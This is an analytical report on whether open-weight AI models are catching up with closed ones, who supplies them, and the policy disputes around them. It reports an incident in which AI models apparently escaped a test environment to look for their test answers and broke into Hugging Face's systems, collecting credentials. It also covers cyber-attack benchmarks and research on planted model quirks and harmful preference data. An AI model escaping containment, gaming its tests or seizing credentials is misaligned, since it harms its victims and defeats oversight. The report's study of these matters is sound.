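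AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match two closed ones from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps. Later that month it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, and Kimi K3 clearly had not matched them. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, in which a model is given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and must turn each into a working attack. Models earn partial credit for steps along the way, such as making the program crash. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The final step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target's machine. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, but Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

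On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The lag on this range therefore depends on whether it is measured by when an open model first succeeds or by when it succeeds regularly.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview, but the comparison is rough because different testers ran the two evaluations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced that ability in Mythos Preview.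 They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about it, but here they conceded that a rival had caught up with one of Anthropic's models.

GLM-5.3 trails the leaders by more on broader cyber tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it first among open models on Epoch's cyber index, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leaders.

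### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest case that the gap is shrinking. They divide recent history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. They conclude that the time halves with each era. It was eight and a half months in the reasoning era. In the current era of agents, it was 4.8 months measured from Opus 4.5 or six months measured from GPT-5.2, and six months is well over half the previous figure. Three eras are also very few to base a trend on. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their benchmarks.

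Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare open and closed models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

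An earlier forecast of this sort failed. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted this result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on the related Progress Index.

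| Measure | Latest lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 by December 2026 | No steady trend since 2024 |
| Epoch AI, general index | 4 months | Roughly stable, perhaps slightly growing |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones | 4 to 6 months | Growing since January 2025 |
| 17 benchmarks, private ones | 8 to 10 months | Growing since January 2025 |
| Dborin, average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months | Stable |
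| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tasks | 5 to 6 months | Shrinking |
| Mozilla, length of task | 4.4 months | Shrinking |
| AISI, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | Shrinking since 2025 |
| Barry, cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Only one measurement |

Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but the change is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate, and Epoch changed its procedure in between. The lag on the 17 benchmarks has grown since R1's release in January 2025, when it was at its smallest, but has shrunk since GPT-4 in 2023. The lag on the Progress Index has risen and fallen, from 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024 to 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

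Most of this evidence fits a roughly constant lag on general tasks better than it fits convergence. The narrowing in AISI's cyber tests is more convincing than the other declines, because one organisation compared many models on the same tasks. But AISI's July figures predate any test of an open model that could match the jump of April 2026. Barry's later figure comes from a different index, so it cannot show whether the narrowing continued.

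### Models and users outside the comparison

The leaders' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones, partly because months can pass between the end of training and release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable. If a 114-day delay were typical, an open model three months behind the best public model would be nearly seven months behind the leader's best unreleased one. Developers of open models also hold theirs back for testing, so the true gap between the laboratories is probably smaller. The comparison also omits some models, because Epoch's index leaves out any without enough public results.

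Long tasks are another weak point. Most benchmarks consist of short problems, whereas much paid work takes days and has no answer key. GLM-5.2 lags more on AISI's range than on its narrow tasks, which suggests that open models fall further behind as tasks get longer, but Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months doesn't fit that pattern. The lag may also be different for visual work. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings.

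Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Users can also fine-tune an open model for a single purpose, and no general index will measure that improvement.

The leading open models are also far too large to run on a home computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

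## What would open collaboration require, and what has it achieved so far?

Developers release most of the open models that come within months of the frontier as finished weights, with little information about how they made them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also has a definition of open-source AI that calls for a data recipe. In August 2026 Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. Supporters of open collaboration want developers to publish their methods and data, outsiders to check them, and everyone to be able to use a fix that one group makes.

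### What outsiders need besides weights

How much outsiders can learn about a model depends on what its developer gives them.

| What outsiders get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|
| Access through the developer's service | Test how the model behaves |
| Weights | Run it privately, fine-tune it and examine its internal activity |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Find out at which stage a behaviour appeared |
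| Training data and code | Trace a behaviour to particular examples and retrain without them |

Collaboration requires more than a complete release. Developers also need common evaluations to tell whether one group's change improved on another's. Paskov and colleagues' review suggests that such evaluations are largely missing.

Someone also has to collect reports of faults and fix them. Open-source software has public catalogues of known flaws, and tools that warn programmers when a component they use appears in one. Models would need an equivalent. Finally, people outside large firms need computing power. Without it, a researcher who has the data and code can study how a model was made but can't test whether a change would improve it.

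### Olmo, Marin and Apertus

Olmo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. In November 2025 Ai2 released *Olmo 3* in sizes up to 32 billion weights and published the whole process behind it, including the training data. Olmo 3 is not close to the frontier, but researchers have used it heavily, and Ai2 now builds some models purely for them. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models that share one design and training recipe, so that researchers can compare how abilities develop at different sizes.

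The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million, to a project in which Ai2 builds open models for scientists. Its computing cluster began operating in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

Marin goes further by letting anyone follow its experiments and training logs as they happen. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes its largest run, which uses computing power donated by the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The model has 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time, and the team planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens. The team also published a prediction of the model's benchmark score, so anyone can see whether it falls short. This first stage of training was due to end on 1 December.

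Marin's run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, counting only the active weights. That is about 40 times as many as INTELLECT-1 needed, but less than a quarter of what GPT-4 used. Better algorithms since 2023 should more than make up the difference, so the model could well surpass GPT-4, though frontier models have also improved a great deal since then.

Both of these American projects rely on money from Nvidia or its chief executive's family. Public funding is another option. A public consortium trained Apertus, the Swiss national model, on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla notes, released the weights, data and training code.

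### Do outsiders find faults?

In one well-documented case, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, investigated Olmo 3's preference training (Ai2, 2026). In this late stage of training, a model sees pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to favour one over the other. The training had made Olmo more capable in general but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as part of a story.

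Standard tests of refusals could show that much, but Goodfire needed the published data to find the cause. The data included pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it, so part of the training had been teaching Olmo to ignore its safeguards. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), the paper behind this work, also found examples that taught the model details of a benchmark, which makes its score on that benchmark unreliable. Another cluster of prompts asked for fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Olmo had become more willing to write such stories, a change that anyone would be unlikely to test for in advance.

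With only the weights, Goodfire could have measured the drop in refusals but not traced it to particular training examples. The case therefore supports open data more than open weights, but the open-weight models nearest the frontier are released without their training data.

Finding a training example that seems to cause a fault is also easier than fixing the fault. The experiments in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* started from an Olmo checkpoint and used four kinds of method, including variants of Goodfire's, to pick out the training examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour. For broad behaviours, removing those examples and retraining the model often worked less well than removing examples at random. Outsiders could discover this only because Ai2 had published enough for them to repeat the training.

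### Research that depends on access

Safety researchers often plant a known quirk in a model and then check whether their tools can detect it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines whether the planting method affects the result. One quirk was a fondness for Italian food. In one version, the researchers worked it into about 1.2% of Olmo 2's preference data and repeated the preference training. In another, they added it after that training was complete. How well the tools worked depended heavily on the method, so a tool that detects a quirk added at the end may not detect one that arises during ordinary training. The experiment required Olmo's original data and a checkpoint from before preference training.

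Other studies have used different parts of the same release:

- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) borrowed most of Olmo 3's later training procedure for a study which found that what a model reads about AI can shape how it behaves.
- *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used Olmo 3's weights to score public training datasets, in order to find where sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user) comes from.
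- Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate which training documents shaped the model's social reasoning.

Aravind Krishnan of Saarland University, who studied how to remove particular facts from Olmo, told Ai2 that such studies are "either infeasible or irrelevant" without models like Olmo. Ai2 has an interest in publishing testimonials, but the studies support this one, because they could not have been done through any closed model's service.

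It is less clear whether safety research needs open models at the frontier. The studies of quirks, sycophancy and removing facts all used Olmo models with one to seven billion weights. Small models are fine for developing methods, but some dangerous behaviour appears only in much more capable systems. Closed developers can let selected outsiders study those systems, as Anthropic did with METR, but can also limit what the outsiders publish.

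### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a company machine. It then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, using their developers' services. This required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it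 left the company.

Days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that they had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to their tests. The safeguards on closed models had therefore delayed the victim of an attack that began inside a closed developer.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so the company has a reason to favor this story. Its account is specific, though, and it also describes the episode as "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for one, and it would still have to send its data to someone else. Attackers, however, can also get the help that GLM-5.2 gives defenders.

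AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that people who run an open model privately don't have to rely on a closed developer's promise to keep their data confidential. They lose this benefit if they use the model through a hosting company, and running it themselves takes money and skill. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure costs as a difficulty with open models and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. A company that can't secure its own servers may not make its data any safer by running a model on them.

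### Prices and local uses

Any firm with enough chips can sell access to an open model if the licence allows it, so hosts compete and can't charge much more than the model costs to run. GLM-5.2's listed price is $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report. Prices per token can exaggerate the saving, because some models use more tokens than others for the same job. In AISI's simulated network attacks, each attempt with GLM-5.2 cost more than half as much as one with Anthropic's Opus models.

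It is harder to show that open models have lowered prices in general. By Mozilla's count, the cheapest model that matches GPT-4 costs about a sixtieth of what such a model did 45 months earlier, roughly a threefold fall each year. Better algorithms and chips would have caused much of that fall without open models. Fable 5 also costs over eleven times as much per token as GLM-5.2, so competition seems to have given customers a cheap alternative without forcing the leader to match its price.

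On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold, the first increase in the list price of an open model. Its customers could look for another company to host the same weights, which isn't possible with a closed model.

Supporters also argue that people who know a task or a community can adapt an open model better than a distant developer would. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. East African farmers diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model small enough to run offline on a phone. These uses are a good reason to keep small models open, but they would continue even if every frontier model stayed closed.

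### How far the comparison with software goes

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July, bases its argument on the history of open-source software. In the 1980s a few programmers challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code, and the movement they started produced software that now supports most of the internet. In *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, Stasenko (2026) argues that open-source AI in this sense does not exist. Stasenko runs Pleias, a company that builds open models, so he is criticizing a field he works in.

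One difference is that people can read code. When a program fails, a programmer can find the faulty lines and show others why they are wrong. Nobody can do this with billions of weights, and training data are only a partial substitute. Checking Olmo 3's 150,000 preference pairs at one a minute, 40 hours a week, would take one person more than a year, and the 2.1 million examples from the previous stage would take about 17 more. Even then, the combined effect of the examples wouldn't be obvious.

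Making code open doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it for flaws. The Heartbleed flaw went unreported for about two years in OpenSSL, a free program that protected much of the web's traffic.

Models are also harder to repair than conventional software. A programmer can often fix a fault by changing a few lines and rebuilding the program at almost no cost. Correcting a model usually takes more training, and Krishnan and two colleagues have shown that removing a particular fact from trained weights can be difficult. Two groups that fine-tune separate copies of a model also can't merge their improvements as reliably as programmers can usually combine changes to different parts of a program.

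The corrected version then has to replace the old copies. *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face by August. Much of this traffic involves very small models that may not need replacing, but the ranking suggests that old versions stay in use for a long time. 凤凰网 reports that developers have also made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, and a correction to Qwen won't reach those automatically.

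Old copies of software also stay in use, but most users want the patch because the flaw puts them at risk. A hospital whose model gives wrong drug doses will want the corrected model for the same reason. Someone who uses a model to commit fraud has no such reason to install a version that refuses. The comparison with software is therefore fairly good for faults that harm the user, but poor for faults that let the user harm others.

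Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues by contrast that the open-source movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. Kelkar argues that open models could easily have the same result, since most people will use them inside someone else's product, where they can't inspect or change anything.

### Konwinski's research commons

In July 2026, Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* proposed a way to give outside researchers the resources they lack. Konwinski co-founded the technology companies Databricks and Perplexity and launched the Laude Institute, which had just held a meeting in San Francisco called Open Frontier. Heath's *The AI frontier is closing* (2026) reports that conversations there centred on the growing power of the leading laboratories.

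In the essay, Konwinski argues that fear of misuse has led people to accept a few companies as gatekeepers, and that these companies have begun to act as if they govern the technology. Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a customer appeared to be using the model to train a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski criticizes the company for assuming the decision was its own to make.

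Konwinski also believes that more researchers at the frontier would make AI safer, because medicine, aviation and engineering improved when people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Openness did help those fields, but regulators also have to approve new drugs and aircraft before the public uses them, so the examples fit the middle path at least as well as they fit open collaboration.

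The proposed commons would bring together universities, companies and public bodies. It would need frontier-scale computing power, access to the best existing models, leading researchers and support staff. Governments, philanthropists and firms would fund it. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars but gives no budget for the commons.

Existing funds are far smaller. If a frontier model costs $2 billion, the $152 million that the NSF and Nvidia committed to Ai2's project would pay for about 8% of one. The Laude Institute's research programme has $17.25 million from the NSF, plus money from the technology industry. It gives eight teams $250,000 each, and they can then compete for a $10 million round of longer-term funding, according to Bak-Coleman's *Oh Laude-y!* (2026).

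Staying at the frontier would also cost more each year. If budgets kept growing 2.4-fold annually, as they did up to 2023, building one new model a year for three years would cost about $18 billion in total.

A commons could accept being further behind the frontier. If the cost of a given capability falls threefold a year, then in a little over two years $152 million would buy the capability of today's $2 billion model. Large models have already become much cheaper to build. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, reports that Arcee, an American company, built an open model with 400 billion weights for about $20 million, although a model's size is a poor guide to its ability.

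Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons won't match the largest private budgets, but hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards ideas the big laboratories overlook. This seems plausible for new designs and evaluation methods, which people can test on small models. Such ideas help less with studying the most capable systems. Fortune reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. That was probably a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't study a model whose behaviour they have good reason to worry about. A commons could work on such models only with the companies' permission, and Konwinski doesn't want researchers to depend on that.

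The newsletter Interconnects also argues that only a consortium of companies can pay for near-frontier open models in the long run, and regards Nvidia's coalition around its Nemotron models as an attempt to start one. The AI Alliance, a group of organisations that supports open AI, is building a consortium called Project Tapestry to share computing power across the world. Shared funding raises the question of who sets the research agenda. Bak-Coleman complains that the Laude programme resembles a start-up accelerator and favours topics that suit the industry. A commons that depends on corporate money could have the same problem on a larger scale.

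Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" but doesn't explain which models the commons would publish, what tests they would have to pass first or who would decide. Those rules would determine whether the commons produced open collaboration or just added another supplier of powerful models to an unregulated market.

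## Who supplies open models, and will they continue?

Konwinski's research commons does not exist yet. A handful of companies supply most of the open models near the frontier, and the leading ones are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 from Alibaba. Any of these companies could decide not to publish its next model.

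### Why give away an expensive model?

A developer that publishes its weights lets other hosts compete for its customers, so it must expect to gain something else.

A little-known company may release an open model to get attention. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, one of Z.ai's product directors, on why the company later opened its models. Li said DeepSeek's R1 had shown that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its own service. Li added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.ai could reach them only by being open.

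A shortage of chips is another reason to publish. Webster explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users while also training the next model. If they publish the weights, others can run the models on their own hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States.

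Larger companies can profit by selling what customers need alongside the model. Alibaba rents out computing power, so a business that builds on its Qwen models may become a cloud customer. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide use of Chinese models also helps developers improve them, which attracts more users.

Giving a model away can also hurt rivals. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists this among five explanations for the Chinese strategy, along with national prestige and low training costs. Falling prices may hurt the leader much more than a follower that earns little from its models. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).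 Anthropic has so far not matched those prices.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to approve of open models. Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to a model if they have its weights, which helps them compete with Nvidia. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut them off. Countries that adopt Chinese models may also adopt Chinese technical standards. The law professor Zhang Huibin, quoted by Cheung and Wang, calls this "using technology to carry rules".

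### From Llama to Qwen

In 2024 the best-known open models came from outside China. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gave as examples Meta's Llama, the French company Mistral's models and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates, but noted that Chinese models were becoming more capable. China's Qwen models then accounted for about 1% of new fine-tuned and adapted versions of open models. By February 2026 their share was 69%, according to figures cited in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia.

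Meta had meanwhile become more cautious. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, one of Meta's newer models crossed a high-risk threshold before the company added safeguards, and was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Meta still publishes smaller models, such as Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal device.

The Chinese companies have also wavered. In April 2026 Z.ai announced a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo, and Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus only through its own service. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the shift to their need to make money. Chinese media had reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers cared more about revenue from the hosted service. With Qwen3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing its largest models, but it followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts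 for a share of their revenue.

| Developer | Weights it has published | Models it has kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama, Muse Glimmer | At least one newer frontier model |
| Alibaba | Most Qwen models, including the largest Qwen3.8 | Qwen3 Max and the strongest Qwen3.6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | Its 2024 flagship and GLM-5-Turbo |
| ByteDance | Some models | Doubao |

American companies still release open models. These include Muse Glimmer, the models from Arcee, Ai2 and Nvidia, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines did the first stage of Inkling's training independently, but Sequoia gives Inkling as an example of a Western model whose developer used Chinese models to generate synthetic training data. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, some American open models would therefore suffer too.

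### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a study of how American companies use Chinese open models. They had begun in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics.

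According to company disclosures reported in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model and sells it under its own name. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

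Total use is hard to measure. Over the preceding year, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But a download doesn't show that anyone used the model. Sales figures also miss some use because companies can use the models without paying for them; neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything.

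The committees concluded that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed ones. The top American open model came tenth in the ranking they consulted. They found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses, and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing helped them bear these losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

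The two chairmen see a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They want a national effort to build American open models, a standard for tracing where a model came from, and restrictions on Chinese models in government work.

This is a political document. Both chairmen are Republicans. They announced the study in a press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), and used its full title to accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models. The committees also chose the three companies as illustrations, so the companies' experience may not be typical.

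The companies' own evidence is the best argument against the claim that they are dependent. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. It also counted a model family as deployed once computing and running costs reached $5,000, so all 25 families together may have cost as little as $125,000. A downloaded model also keeps working whatever its developer does, whereas a telephone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier.

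The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Their better security argument is that hosting a model in America doesn't change how it behaves. They cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

They also describe open release as a deliberate state strategy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but a central plan doesn't easily explain why ByteDance keeps Doubao closed or why Alibaba keeps changing its mind. The companies' commercial interests explain these choices better, though state support may make it easier for them to afford open releases.

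Other critics oppose restriction as a remedy. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that hinder American open models the greatest potential threat to the country's lead. A writer for Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but cannot decide who leads when developers worldwide are improving the same models. These objections to bans don't count against the committees' call for an American alternative, which many opponents of restrictions also want.

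### Openness and control in Beijing

In July 2026 Reuters, citing three unnamed sources, reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent the previous month discussing possible limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part in the discussions (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, 2026). Two of the sources said the limits could cover both closed and more open models, but officials had not settled the scope and might apply the limits only to future models.

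Officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence. They seem to have seen advanced models more as a national asset to protect than as a danger to the rest of the world.

On 17 July China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke at an AI conference in Shanghai and called the moment a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China reports in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Openness was the first of four principles in the speech. The second was to keep AI secure and controllable, and Xi ended by asking for better protection against losing control of it. Webster thinks some observers overlooked this when they concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. In Webster's reading, the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

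Webster thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to lead Beijing to choose control, because the state already monitors the internet closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster suggests that a growing cyber threat to China, or proof that a model had helped someone make a new pathogen, could change officials' minds. Even then, they might require developers to remove dangerous training data but let them keep publishing. Officials may also expect American companies to run into new dangers first, because American models are some months ahead. That would give Beijing time to stop a release.

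Webster wondered whether officials would accept an open model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, and Z.ai published its weights. The government announced draft export controls in October, which CNAS describes as a potential shift away from open weights. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

Any restrictions may come in tiers. At a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers of basic open models only have to register them. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, while those that bear on national security would generally stay unpublished. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the publication of models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws.

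These proposals resemble the middle path, with one government making the decisions. But a rule that keeps a model inside China would protect a national advantage without necessarily preventing misuse there. It would also be almost impossible to enforce for open weights, because a single user could send a copy abroad. A ban on overseas access to an open model therefore amounts to a ban on publishing it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks the country's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download.

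### Countries that build on someone else's weights

After Beijing announced its draft, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warned foreign governments and companies about relying on open weights. His essay, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, is about "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it depends on. A government that adapts an open model to its own language can keep that version indefinitely. But it still can't build the underlying model, so when that version falls too far behind, the government again needs someone else to publish a better model.

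Many countries rely on open models developed abroad. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. By Consensus Drift's count, six national projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, relied wholly or partly on Mistral's models, and Mistral has since had a quiet year. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it will only replace one dependency with another. In July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Cheung and Wang think it will mainly offer them access to models.

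Relying on a closed American model can be riskier still. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government later lifted its controls on Fable, but a ministry that depended on it would have lost service in the meantime through no fault of its own. Neither Washington nor Beijing could order the shutdown of a model already running on the ministry's own computers.

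*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that African developers choose models for their affordability, accessibility and the control they allow. A Chinese open model may be a sensible choice on those grounds, even for a developer who expects the supply to end. That risk is easier to manage if the developer can replace the model without rebuilding the rest of the system.

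### The industry letter

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed Washington and Silicon Valley, because the model came close to the American frontier at a much lower price. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American ones. On 24 July a group of companies replied with the letter that compares open weights to open-source software. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies had signed it by early August.

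The signatories acknowledge that open release carries risks, but argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions", help start-ups and researchers obtain computing power, and invest in shared datasets and tests. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and say that targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying.

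Most of the signatories would also benefit commercially.

| Signatories | Examples | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More customers who need their own hardware |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI | Models to sell that others paid to train |
| Developers of open models | Meta, Mistral, Arcee | Freedom to keep publishing |
| Businesses that use AI | DoorDash, Uber, Spotify | Lower prices and more choice of supplier |
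| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the start-ups they fund |

DoorDash signed the letter in the same month that the House committees extended their investigation to the company. Google and OpenAI are harder to place in the table because they sell closed models that compete with open ones. They signed late, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Perhaps they wanted to avoid the criticism that Anthropic received for declining to sign, or to discourage regulation that might later reach them too.

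An argument can be right even if it benefits the company making it, and the other side has interests too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on Chinese open models but acknowledged that one would protect Anthropic from competition.

The letter doesn't mention China or commit anyone to publishing a model. A company can sign it, keep its best models closed and still profit from those that Moonshot or Alibaba gives away. The letter therefore shows how many businesses want a supply of open models, but not that any of them will pay for it.

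### How the supply could dry up

Money is the most obvious problem. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* described the long-term prospects of the Chinese companies' business models as uncertain, and the House committees found that the companies were still losing large sums a year later. If hosts agree to share their revenue, developers could keep publishing near-frontier models, though on less generous terms. If hosts refuse and the state stops covering the losses, developers will have to reserve their best models for paying customers.

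Commercial success could have the same effect. A start-up that gives away its model because customers don't trust its service, or because it has too few chips to serve everyone, loses that reason once it has loyal customers and enough hardware. Alibaba already has the hardware, which may be why it has published its best models less consistently than DeepSeek or Moonshot.

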